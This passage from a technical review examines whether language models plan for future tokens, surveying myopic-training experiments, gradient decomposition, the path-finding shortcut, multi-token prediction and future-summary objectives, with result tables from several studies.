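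More training would probably not have helped the myopic models. *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* (2024), a summary by one of the researchers for a general technical audience, reports that the ordinary model's error stayed at zero for most of the run, while the myopic model's error stayed at its starting value throughout.

The experiment shows that next-token training can produce pre-caching when the task requires it. It gives little evidence of how often ordinary text requires it, because the numbers are random and the sine is designed to be useless at its own position.

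### Multiplication and filler tokens

Multiplication is a less artificial case. The digits of the two numbers to be multiplied are random, so computing partial products while the model processes those digits doesn't help it predict the next token. The partial products become useful only when the model starts predicting the answer.

Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on 10 million multiplication problems. The numbers had up to eight digits, written in reverse order and padded with zeros to the same length. A model scored a point only if it got the entire answer right. Both models were almost perfect when either number had three digits or fewer, but they differed widely on some harder problems:

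| Digits in the two numbers | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 99% | 26% |
| 7 and 4 | 96% | 60% |
| 6 and 5 | 59% | 27% |

Wu and colleagues then trained new models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros carry no information and are easy to predict, so a model that prepares for later tokens can use those positions for other computation. On problems with two five-digit numbers, the myopic model's accuracy was 39 per cent with the shorter padding and 5 per cent with the longer. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding, reaching 99 per cent. They suggest that the longer input made it harder for the myopic model to attend to the right digits, and that the ordinary model made up for this by calculating while it processed the zeros.

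The result fits a prediction in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that a model will use most of its computation for later tokens when the next token is easy to predict. It is also relevant to safety, because a reader of the model's output can't see the useful work it does on meaningless tokens. Wu and colleagues propose that myopic models might be easier to interpret for this reason. However, myopia removed most of the model's ability on some multiplication problems.

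### GPT-2 on ordinary text

On natural language, the same architecture lost much less. Wu and colleagues trained four versions from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, cut to 64 tokens each:

| Version | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| Current token only | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats, so the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability than the ordinary model did. The last version, called a transformer bigram, could not read anything from earlier positions. The ordinary model's loss was 2.05 nats lower than the bigram's, and the myopic model's was 1.93 nats lower. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without any training signal to prepare that context for later use. This is the main evidence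 that breadcrumbs account for most of what small language models pass forward.

The comparison somewhat overstates the value of breadcrumbs, because the baseline model knows only the current token. Much of the 2.05 nats must come from the last few words, which a myopic model can use without any preparation. A baseline that could see the earlier words, but nothing the network had computed about them, would separate the value of the words from the value of the breadcrumbs.

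The locally myopic version tests whether the ordinary model loses next-token accuracy by preparing for later tokens. At each position, it read the hidden states that the frozen ordinary model had produced for earlier tokens, but used all its own computation to predict the next token. It improved on the ordinary model by 0.02 nats, so the ordinary model seems to lose very little next-token accuracy by preparing. However, the bonus is defined by the best possible parameters, which training may not have found, so 0.02 could be an underestimate.

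The loss at each position shows the trade-off more clearly. Wu and colleagues ran the ordinary and myopic models on books from PG-19. The myopic model predicted better at the start of a passage, but soon fell behind as the preceding text grew longer and the missing preparation began to matter. Over the whole sample, the losses were 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one. The myopic model's early lead is expected if ordinary training uses some of a limited network's capacity for later tokens. It is the most direct support in these experiments for janus's claim that models sacrifice next-token accuracy for accuracy further on, but the sacrifice is small.

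Wu and colleagues also examined the gradient itself in Pythia-410M, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The part that improves each position's own prediction was consistently larger than the part that improves later predictions. They conclude that the next token dominates training, which is a reasonable reading, but the size of each part doesn't alone determine its effect. A small gradient component that keeps the same direction can move the parameters further than a large one that keeps changing direction, and the sine task shows that a feature can depend entirely on the part of the gradient that comes from later positions.

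### Whether the gap grows with size

A larger network has more capacity, which should make trade-offs between predictions less severe, but it can also learn more elaborate computations that depend on preparation. These two effects would change the myopia gap in opposite directions, so its relationship to network size has to be measured.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 10 million 64-token passages, once with ordinary training and once with myopic training. The gap in loss between the two versions grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, and scores on language benchmarks showed a similar pattern. They conclude that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot.

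The main weakness of this experiment is that every run started from the published Pythia weights, which ordinary training had produced, because the 10 million passages were too few to train the larger models from scratch. This could bias the gap either way. Features that the original training had developed for later use may have survived the myopic training, which would make the gap too small. Or the myopic runs may have had to reorganise a network that relied on preparation, while the ordinary runs did not, which would make the gap too large. If bigger models already relied more on preparation, they would also have had more to reorganise, and the gap could grow with size partly for that reason.

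The amount of training poses a similar problem. A reader asked in *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* whether training both models for the same number of steps was unfair to the myopic one. The reply was that any unfairness could only make the myopic model look worse, which strengthens the conclusion that GPT-2 does little pre-caching. That is right for GPT-2, but in the Pythia models the same unfairness would exaggerate the gap and weaken the conclusion that pre-caching matters. Wu and colleagues also did not report a local myopia bonus for Pythia, so it is unclear whether the larger models give up any next-token accuracy to prepare for later tokens or prepare using spare capacity.

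Informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, avoid some of these problems. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, researchers there trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters on the same data. They tuned the training settings separately for each type, whereas Wu and colleagues used the same settings for both. The myopic models performed only slightly worse at 117 million parameters, and the gap grew with scale. Wu and colleagues also found a small gap in GPT-2 small, which is close to that size. But no figures have been published, and according to the post, the runs should not be treated as strong evidence. The agreement between the two sets of experiments makes it more likely that the gap grows with scale, but doesn't show how fast.

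Model size isn't the only thing that affects the gap between ordinary and myopic training, as a more recent experiment with very small models shows. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained four-layer models on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten runs of each type, the average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times the one in GPT-2 small, and means that the myopic models typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability as the ordinary ones did.

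Differences between the experiments may explain why this result appears to contradict the idea that small models do little pre-caching. The data were different, and the TinyStories models were trained for only 1,000 steps. The method may also have been stricter. Before a later position can use a hidden state, the network converts it into a key, which determines how well it matches a query, and a value, which carries the information. Wu and colleagues let errors at later positions adjust the conversion weights. Rofin and colleagues describe a version that stops the gradient after the conversion, so those weights learn only from how each position uses its own key and value. A model trained this way loses both the pressure to prepare information for later positions and part of the signal for learning to read earlier ones, which could account for some of the larger gap.

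All the language experiments with reported figures used texts of 64 tokens, or about a paragraph, which gives a model little room to prepare for distant tokens. In GPT-2 small, the gap widened as the preceding text grew longer, so it might be larger for models trained on whole documents. But longer texts also repeat more names and topics, which provide many breadcrumbs and might keep the gap small.

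As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a myopic language model larger than the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, or to have repeated the Pythia experiment from scratch at that size. The evidence that the gap grows with model size therefore comes from one measured series and one set of informal runs, both with models far smaller than those now in commercial use.

### What remains without pre-caching

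Even when the gradient between positions is blocked, a model can still compute things that are useless for its next prediction. Rofin and colleagues identify another cause, which they call circuit sharing. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, something it learns at one position also operates at others. For example, some texts continue "the Eiffel Tower" with "in Paris", so retrieving the tower's location helps almost immediately. The weights trained to retrieve it in those texts may also retrieve it when the next word is "is", where it doesn't help.

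They therefore divide the gradient into three parts for any given hidden state:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{shared}}.$$

The direct part of the training signal reaches a hidden state from the prediction at its own position, and the pre-cached part reaches it from later predictions. The shared part does not pass through that state but still changes the weights that produce it. Myopic training removes only the pre-cached part. An experiment that also removed sharing gave the model one set of weights for the first part of each sequence and another for the rest.

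They tried all four combinations on two simple tasks. In each, the model read ten random tokens and then had to produce an answer. In the first task, the correct answer was the most common token so far. In the second, it was the token that had most often followed "A", which requires the model to record at each position whether the preceding token was "A" and use that information later. Every version learned the first task, and the least accurate reached 96 per cent. On the second, both versions with ordinary gradients were at least 99 per cent accurate, while both myopic versions reached only 76 per cent.

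These results help explain why myopic training hurt performance so much on the sine task and so little in GPT-2. When the tokens are random, the preceding token does not help predict the next one, so myopic training does not reward the model for recording it. In English, the preceding word helps a lot, so a myopic model records it, and later positions can use the record. A computation survives myopic training if its intermediate steps are useful somewhere for predicting the next token.

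Rofin and colleagues trained each model twice, with the same starting weights and data order, to find out which part of the gradient had produced a particular feature. After the first run, they used probes to find the direction in the hidden state that represented the feature. During the second, they measured at every step how far each part of the gradient moved the model towards its final representation of the feature.

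They applied this method to a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent the state of the board, although they receive only a list of moves. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient, in units that are meaningful only for this comparison.

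| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that did not affect the next move, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The model learned these squares through sharing and, to a lesser extent, pre-caching, and represented them less accurately than squares that did affect the move. A myopic version trained less stably, performed worse and represented the board much less well. The attribution covers only one training run and the 16 central squares, and the results varied considerably between stages of the game.

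In the TinyStories models, pre-caching contributed little to grammatical features. Probes could identify parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well in myopic models as in ordinary ones. The one exception among the features tested was a token's position in the original story, which the models had to infer because they were trained on excerpts. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than the direct part of the gradient did. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching, but they base this on the difference in loss rather than on a comparison of stories written by the two types of model.

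Circuit sharing also limits what myopic training could offer as a safety measure. Wu and colleagues hoped that a myopic model would be easier to understand because everything it computed at a position would help predict the next token. With shared weights, that is true only on average over positions. The model may compute things at one position that serve no purpose there, and later positions may still use them.

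### Pre-caching in a larger model

Retraining a large model twice would be too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used an indirect test on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. They took some 14,500 features from one of its middle layers, removed each in turn from texts where it was strongly active, and recorded how the model's predictions changed. For each feature they calculated

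$$Q = \frac{\text{total change in the predictions at later positions}}{\text{change in the prediction of the next token}} .$$

A high $Q$ suggests that a feature mainly serves later tokens, and a low $Q$ that it mainly serves the next one. A feature for the word "An" had a $Q$ of 0.011, so nearly all of its effect was on the next token. The highest $Q$, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for programming terms related to defining classes and methods. Features related to code and formal structure were unusually common at both extremes. This fits the multiplication experiments and the task with "A", in which myopic training did the most harm to exact, multi-step procedures.

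Rofin and colleagues then asked whether the features with high $Q$ let a probe predict later tokens from a hidden state, as in *Future Lens* by Pal and colleagues. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. Features with high $Q$ contributed less than those with low $Q$. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, since most of the information a probe uses to predict later tokens seems to come from features that the model uses for the next one.

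The result is good evidence about what probes detect, but weaker evidence about how much models prepare for later tokens. A linear map detects information that already resembles a prediction of a later token. Preparation is often an intermediate result, such as the sine of a number or a record that the preceding token was "A", that later layers must process before it indicates any particular token. Such a feature would have a high $Q$ but contribute little to the map. $Q$ also has limits, because it describes the finished model rather than its training, and linking the two requires assuming that the model fits its data perfectly. A feature that mostly serves later tokens in the finished model could have begun as a breadcrumb that later positions learned to use.

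## Objectives that ask for more than the next token

An ideal next-token predictor is also ideal at predicting further ahead, so training it to predict later tokens directly could not improve it. Developers add these targets because real models are trained on limited data and may learn a solution that fits the training text but fails on new text. Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens during training, can make such solutions easier to learn.

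### A planning task that next-token training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small path-finding problem to show how this happens. Several paths lead out from a central node, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the input lists the links 12→9, 7→5, 3→12, 5→1, 7→3 and 1→8, in random order, then gives 7 as the start and 9 as the goal. The answer is 7, 3, 12, 9.

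The easy way to find the path from 7 to 9 is to work backwards. Only 12 leads to 9, only 3 leads to 12, and only 7 leads to 3. Under teacher forcing, however, the model can predict most of the path without planning. When it has to predict 12, its input already contains the correct 3, so it can look up the link that starts with 3. It can then find 9 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The lookup fails only at the first step, because two links start with 7.

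The next-token loss still rewards planning here. On new graphs with two paths, a model that guesses evenly at the first step has an expected loss of 0.693 nats there, and a model that plans has zero loss. But planning is hard to learn. Once the model has learned the lookup, the later nodes produce almost no gradient, so it must learn the rest from its loss on the first node. To predict that node, the network must chain several backward lookups, and a chain with one wrong step does no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there are 10,000 possible chains. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, the search takes exponentially longer as the number of steps grows. They also list exceptions, such as a network that already tends to repeat one operation at every step, which would have only ten chains to try.

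They trained models on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, pretrained on ordinary text, wrote the whole path correctly.

| Graph | Ordinary training | Answers reversed | Correct history hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths, length 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths, length 20 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 paths, length 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
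| 10 paths, length 5 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 paths, length 5 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than picking a path at random. A smaller transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, did about as badly. Except on the graphs with 20 paths, the models fitted their training examples perfectly, so they must have memorised the first nodes. The failure therefore appears in the expected loss on new graphs, not in the training loss.

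Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that path to its end at least about 96 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal (again except with 20 paths). When they supplied the correct first node, the small transformer nearly always finished the path, even at length 40, so accumulating errors did not cause the failure. GPT-2 Large also failed when its only task was to predict the first node. The shortcut therefore does harm because it lets models predict the later nodes without learning the intermediate steps those targets could have taught, not because it makes the first node harder to predict.

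Writing the answers in reverse solved the problem almost completely, because each step then needs only one lookup. The model still learned by next-token prediction with teacher forcing. This fix works only if the developer knows which order is easier.

The other fix, called teacherless training, hides the correct history. If $c$ is the description of the graph and $r_1, \ldots, r_m$ is the answer, the loss is

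$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid c, \underbrace{s, \ldots, s}_{i-1}),$$

where $s$ is a dummy token that stands in for each earlier node. The model can no longer look up the next node from the last one, so it has to work out every node from the graph. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, as it would if it worked backwards from the goal. This is good evidence of a longer horizon, because the model can't reliably choose the first node without using the links that come after it.

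However, teacherless training is unreliable. The small transformer learned only the easiest graphs, and Mamba learned none. In most cases the models could not even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up study, also describes the method as inconsistent.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a similar failure might affect stories. If a model can predict a plot's resolution from the preceding backstory, it may never learn that the author planned the backstory in advance, and it might then write arbitrary twists. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Base models do learn to plan some articles and rhymes from next-token training, so teacher forcing doesn't prevent all lookahead.

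### Multi-token prediction

Researchers had tried predicting several tokens at once before, but the version now in common use comes from Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. Their network has a shared trunk and $n$ separate outputs, each of which predicts one of the next $n$ tokens. The loss is

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta^{(i)}(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t),$$

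where $p_\theta^{(i)}$ is the output for the token $i$ places ahead. With $n = 1$ this is the next-token loss, apart from the averaging. The outputs give marginal and not joint probabilities, so the model normally generates text with the first output alone.

The added loss terms penalise a model for delaying computation that it needs for later tokens. In "The capital of France is Paris", a next-token model doesn't need to retrieve "Paris" until it processes "is". With $n = 2$, the model predicts the next two tokens at each position, so it also has to predict "Paris" at "France", and its loss there is higher if it has not yet retrieved the name. Next-token training would reward early retrieval only if it improved a later prediction.

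The added terms don't reward steering the text, because the targets still come from existing text. But all the outputs share the trunk, so if its capacity is limited, training may lower next-token accuracy somewhat to improve predictions of later tokens.

Gloeckle and colleagues offer two explanations for why this might help, both of which they call speculation. One is that the loss gives extra weight to important choices. Suppose a passage is easy to predict except for one word that determines what follows. With four outputs, ten terms of the loss depend on guessing that word in advance, while an ordinary word accounts for four. With $n$ outputs, the numbers are $n(n+1)/2$ and $n$.

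The other explanation uses information theory. If $X$ is the next token and $Y$ the one after it, the lowest possible losses add up to

$$H(X) + H(Y) = H(X \mid Y) + 2\,I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X),$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is the information that the two tokens share. Next-token prediction of $X$ counts the shared information only once, since $H(X) = H(X \mid Y) + I(X;Y)$. In the earlier two-token example, the second count is the 0.673 nats by which the separate outputs' lowest total loss exceeded the next-token predictor's. Training on both tokens therefore puts more weight on information that matters for the continuation. But the formula describes how unpredictable the text is, and a greater weight does not guarantee that a network can learn to predict it.

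### Results on code and ordinary text

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code. They removed a layer from the trunk for each output they added, to keep the comparison fair. The smallest models did worse with multi-token prediction, but the 13-billion-parameter model solved 12 per cent more problems on HumanEval and 17 per cent more on MBPP, two tests of short programming problems.

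They also varied the prediction distance in models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved on the first attempt. For APPS, a harder programming test, the figures cover the introductory problems.

| Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
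| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

Predicting four tokens at a time worked best on the first two tests, and models that predicted six or eight did worse on HumanEval than those that predicted one. Models that read single bytes instead of tokens gained more. Predicting eight bytes raised the MBPP score from 19.3 to 32.3 per cent, but predicting 32 bytes raised it only to 23.0. A token in this data is about 2.7 bytes, so eight bytes are about three tokens. The best distance in both cases was roughly three or four tokens, which is far too short to describe the plan of a program. The extra outputs may still have taught the models features that help them plan further ahead, but these scores alone don't show that.

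The gains shrank with more training. After four passes over the data, a trillion tokens in total, the four-token model was 2.4 points ahead of the next-token model on MBPP, level with it on HumanEval and 1.1 points behind on APPS. For models trained on English text, predicting two tokens made no difference to the average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and predicting four lowered it. Multi-token models wrote better summaries, but their lead narrowed with more data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two-token model was ahead after 200 billion tokens and behind after 500 billion. The four-token model was behind at both points.

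A small experiment by Gloeckle and colleagues suggests why an advantage might disappear. They trained models on children's stories and tested them on invented two-token names. Once a name has appeared, the model can predict its second token by copying it. At 30 million parameters and below, models trained to predict the next two tokens were much better at this, but at 100 million the advantage had disappeared. Training on a richer mixture of books and stories also removed the advantage for all but the two smallest models. In their account, the extra target helps the network learn to carry information between positions, after which the next-token loss is enough. The extra target thus helped models learn a useful feature sooner, but larger models learned it without that help.

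Results from further training on competitive programming problems also suggest that multi-token prediction produces better features. The best results came from a model that first learned to predict four tokens and then trained on these problems with only the next-token loss, so its advantage must have been in the shared trunk. The result does not show whether the trunk had learned to look further ahead or only to represent code better.

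### Faster decoding and use in large models

The extra outputs also speed up generation, even if the model doesn't plan any better. They propose the next few tokens, and the main output checks the proposals all at once and keeps those that match its own choices. In one of Gloeckle and colleagues' models, the main output accepted 2.5 of every 3 proposed tokens on code, and generation was three times as fast. The method works because many tokens, such as closing brackets and the rest of a variable name, are easy to predict.

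Models trained only to predict the next token already contain some of the information needed to predict several tokens ahead. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) describes how to fine-tune such a model to output several tokens at once without making its next-token generation worse. The model can then decode faster and does not need a different objective in its initial training.

*Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have used multi-token prediction in DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-3, MiMo and Nemotron-3. This is weak evidence about how far ahead these models predict, since faster decoding would be reason enough to use it.

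DeepSeek's version also differs in what it rewards. Its loss is

$$-\sum_t \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\theta^{(k)}(x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t+k-1}).$$

An added output that predicts the token two places ahead receives the trunk's hidden state and the true next token. Ideally, it would give the same probabilities as a next-token predictor one position later. Unlike in ordinary training, the true next token reaches the added output without passing through the trunk, so the trunk's hidden state must already contain most of what the following prediction needs. This directly rewards the trunk for preparing for that prediction, but does not require the model to guess the token in between.

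### Multi-token prediction on planning tasks

Planning tasks test lookahead more clearly than general benchmarks do. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) returned to the path-finding problem with two paths of five nodes. A next-token model stayed at 50 per cent accuracy even with up to half a million examples. A model trained to predict the next two tokens reached 100 per cent, although it used only its first output to write answers, one token at a time.

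They then tried a version where the path branches at every intermediate node, so that looking up the previous node no longer gives the next one. Next-token models began to learn this task as data and model size grew, which supports the claim that the shortcut caused the original failure. Multi-token models were still better in most settings, so avoiding the shortcut can't be their only advantage.

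Huang and colleagues' analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer suggests another explanation. In a graph with three nodes per path, the model has to find the node between the start and the goal. It can do this if the first layer attends to the goal and the second finds the node that leads to it. Huang and colleagues prove that the network can represent this solution, but that ordinary training starts by moving the first layer away from it. The second layer is still untrained at that point, so it passes back a misleading gradient. With two-token prediction, the added output reads the first layer directly, and its target is the goal, which appears in the input just before the start node. The first layer learns to copy the goal, and the second can then learn to find the node that leads to it.

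In this case the extra target was very easy to predict, and it helped by making a useful intermediate step easier to learn. The trained model still plans, because it works back from the goal to choose the first step. The proof covers only the simplified network, but Huang and colleagues report similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

They also found gains on two other tasks. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, training on seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent. In 3-SAT, where the model must assign true or false to variables so that a logical formula holds, accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with one token to 28.2 with two, 69.5 with three and 87.5 with seven, though it was 63.1 with four. The 3-SAT results are fairly strong evidence of more lookahead, because the first assignment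 must be compatible with the later ones and accuracy mostly rose with prediction distance. But *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cautions that better behaviour does not guarantee a consistent internal model, because a network may have found a different shortcut.

Predicting nearby tokens works less well on longer paths. Mahajan and colleagues trained models on 200,000 graphs with two paths. At length 6, accuracy rose from 45 per cent with next-token training to 66 per cent with one added output and 98 per cent with three. At length 8, accuracy stayed between 45 and 48 per cent with zero to four added outputs. Huang and colleagues used shorter paths and up to two and a half times as much data, which may explain why they needed only one added output.

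### Future summary prediction

Adding a separate output for every later token soon becomes impractical. Mahajan and colleagues instead add a single output that predicts a summary of the text to come:

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(A(x_1, \ldots, x_t),\, a_t\big)\right].$$

Here $L_{\text{next}}$ is the next-token loss, $A$ is the added output, $a_t$ is the summary of the text from position $t+2$ onwards, and $\ell$ measures the difference between $A$ and $a_t$. They tried two kinds of summary.

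The simpler kind, a "bag of words", records which tokens occur in a window of later text but not where. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, $a_{t,v}$ is 1 if the token occurs in the window and 0 if it does not. If $q_v$ is the probability that the added output gives to its occurring, the loss is

$$-\sum_v w_v\left[a_{t,v} \log q_v + (1 - a_{t,v}) \log(1 - q_v)\right],$$

where the weights $w_v$ can give more importance to informative words. This loss is lowest when each $q_v$ equals the true probability that the token will occur. It rewards a model for working out what a passage will mention even if the exact wording is unpredictable.

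Training with a bag-of-words summary gave 100 per cent accuracy on the path-finding task at both lengths. At the first step, the added output has to predict all the later nodes on the correct path. Some of these nodes are one lookup away from the goal and others are several, so training rewards each backward step the network learns. This removes the all-or-nothing difficulty that Bachmann and Nagarajan described.

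But a long window contains many words unrelated to the present one. Mahajan and colleagues showed this with sequences of unrelated groups, each with three "children" followed by their "parent". Knowing the parent in advance makes the children easier to predict, but knowing the later groups doesn't help. The bag of words helped models learn faster when there were few groups, but the benefit disappeared with more than six.

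For their second kind of summary, they train another language model to read text backwards and predict each token from what follows it. The summary $a_t$ is this reverse model's hidden state after it has read from the end of the text back to position $t+2$. Its state should emphasise whatever in the later text helps to identify the token at $t+1$. The added output learns to match it under the loss

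$$\ell = \lVert A(x_1, \ldots, x_t) - a_t \rVert^2.$$

The output that minimizes this loss is the average of the reverse model's states over all possible continuations of the text, so committing to one continuation doesn't lower the loss, and details the model can't predict average out. With these summaries, models learned the grouped sequences faster for every number of groups. However, every method eventually produced perfect sequences, so the summaries didn't improve what the final model could do.

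### Future summaries in large models

Mahajan and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 250 billion tokens and 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion. Every model except the next-token baseline had one added output. The table shows the larger models' scores as percentages. ARC consists of multiple-choice questions, MATH has harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, and HumanEval+ is an extended version of HumanEval. For mathematics and code, a problem counted as solved if any of a model's 16 attempts was correct. All the models used only their next-token output to answer.

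| Added target | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 53.1 | 71.6 | 34.2 | 65.7 | 47.8 |
| Token after next | 73.6 | 55.2 | 67.8 | 30.9 | 67.2 | 54.1 |
| Token after next, DeepSeek's version | 61.7 | 42.6 | 70.4 | 33.5 | 67.8 | 52.6 |
| Random later token, window of 4 | 72.2 | 49.4 | 63.9 | 27.7 | 65.8 | 50.8 |
| Random later token, window of 32 | 56.4 | 37.9 | 59.8 | 27.1 | 61.1 | 45.9 |
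| Bag of words, window of 12 | 73.7 | 56.2 | 69.9 | 33.1 | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Bag of words, window of 100 | 66.2 | 45.9 | 71.4 | 33.1 | 67.1 | 50.0 |
| Reverse model's state | 76.6 | 55.9 | 70.5 | 35.1 | 68.3 | 54.1 |

The reverse-model summary did best overall, averaging 2.7 points above next-token training. If the main benefit were a longer horizon, one would expect clear gains on mathematics problems, which require several connected steps. But the model was 1.1 points behind on GSM8K, and its 0.9-point lead on MATH is smaller than the standard error of its own score. One of the largest gains was on ARC-Easy, where the model only has to choose an answer, and better features would explain that more naturally than better planning. The 6.3-point gain on HumanEval+ could have either cause.

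Mahajan and colleagues emphasise the improvement over ordinary multi-token prediction in mathematics, about 3 points on GSM8K and 4 on MATH. Most of this gain recovers what multi-token prediction had lost relative to next-token training. At 3 billion parameters, the reverse-model summary raised the GSM8K score to 43.6 per cent, from 41.0 with next-token training, but made almost no difference on MATH. DeepSeek's version was better on most tasks at that size, but at 8 billion parameters it scored about 10 points below next-token training on both parts of ARC.

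Predicting further ahead did not consistently help. When the target was one randomly chosen later token, scores fell on every test as the window grew from 4 to 32 tokens. A distant token is often unpredictable, and its position carries little information. Widening the bag of words from 12 to 100 tokens raised the score on GSM8K by 1.5 points but lowered it by 7.5 on ARC-Easy and 10.3 on ARC-Challenge. *AdaMTP* (2026) responds to the same problem by varying how far ahead the model predicts. Its training method ignores any target beyond a boundary in meaning.

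The comparison also doesn't account for the computation used to train the reverse model. That model is as big as the main one and trains for as many steps, so the method roughly doubles the total computation. Mahajan and colleagues consider this reasonable when computing power is easier to obtain than new data, and they note that one reverse model could be reused for several later models. They did not test what next-token training could achieve with the extra computation.

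### Next-token accuracy and overfitting

If the added targets made a model use much of its capacity on later tokens, its next-token loss should rise. At 8 billion parameters, the reverse-model summary raised the loss only slightly on two collections of unseen text, from 1.353 to 1.363 nats on the first and from 0.933 to 0.937 on the second. The first increase means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1 per cent less probability. Its top guess was still right slightly more often. DeepSeek's version reduced the loss on the second collection to 0.922, so the added targets sometimes improve next-token prediction.

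Added targets helped most clearly when data were scarce. Mahajan and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on a fixed total number of tokens, drawn from smaller and smaller collections of text, down to 5 billion tokens repeated 50 times. Models trained only to predict the next token deteriorated fastest as the collections shrank. With 12.5 billion tokens repeated 20 times, every method with added targets had a lower next-token loss on new text than next-token training did. At 8 billion parameters, with 50 billion tokens repeated 20 times, every such method also had a higher average benchmark score.

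We would expect this effect from regularisation, which is anything in training that discourages a model from memorising its examples. A model that has to predict several things from the same hidden state can't as easily rely on the peculiarities of one target. The benefit appears in next-token predictions, so it is not evidence that the model looks further ahead. It may still be a good reason for developers who repeat their training data to use these objectives.

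### Predicting inserted text or hidden states

Some methods keep the next-token loss but alter the training text. As Mahajan and colleagues describe it, TRELAWNEY, a 2025 method, copies a stretch of later text to an earlier point and encloses it in special markers. In a detective story, a marked sentence naming the culprit might appear soon after the opening. The loss then rewards the model for predicting the ending from the opening, and then the middle given the ending. Because the model predicts the inserted passage one token at a time, it learns a joint distribution over its tokens and doesn't need separate outputs. Mahajan and colleagues object that a randomly chosen stretch may miss the important part of the later text. The poor scores for random later tokens are consistent with this, though those models predicted a single token and had no inserted text.

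Other objectives replace exact tokens with targets that are easier to predict. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists one that trains the model to predict the relative order of later tokens, and another that trains it to predict "concepts" spanning several tokens.

Next-latent prediction, also from 2025, has the network predict its own later hidden states. In outline, it adds a term of the form

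$$D\big(P(h_t, x_{t+1}),\, h_{t+1}\big),$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, $P$ is a small network that predicts the next state from the present one and the next token, and $D$ measures the error. To make this error small, $h_t$ must already contain whatever $h_{t+1}$ will take from the earlier text. The term therefore rewards a hidden state that summarises everything later positions will need, including information that doesn't help with the next token.

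Unlike a later token, a later hidden state depends on the network's own parameters. If training could also adjust $h_{t+1}$, it could reduce this error by making later states easier to predict, even if they carried less information. The next-token loss would counteract this wherever the lost information mattered for prediction. Applying stop-gradient to $h_{t+1}$, as myopic training does to earlier states, removes the direct pressure to make later states easier to predict.

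## Whether models gain by making the future easier to predict

A network that predicts its own later hidden states could lower its loss by making those states simpler. A language model could similarly lower its loss by favouring words that lead to easy continuations, but only if its predictions change the text that it later has to predict.

### Text that does and does not depend on the model

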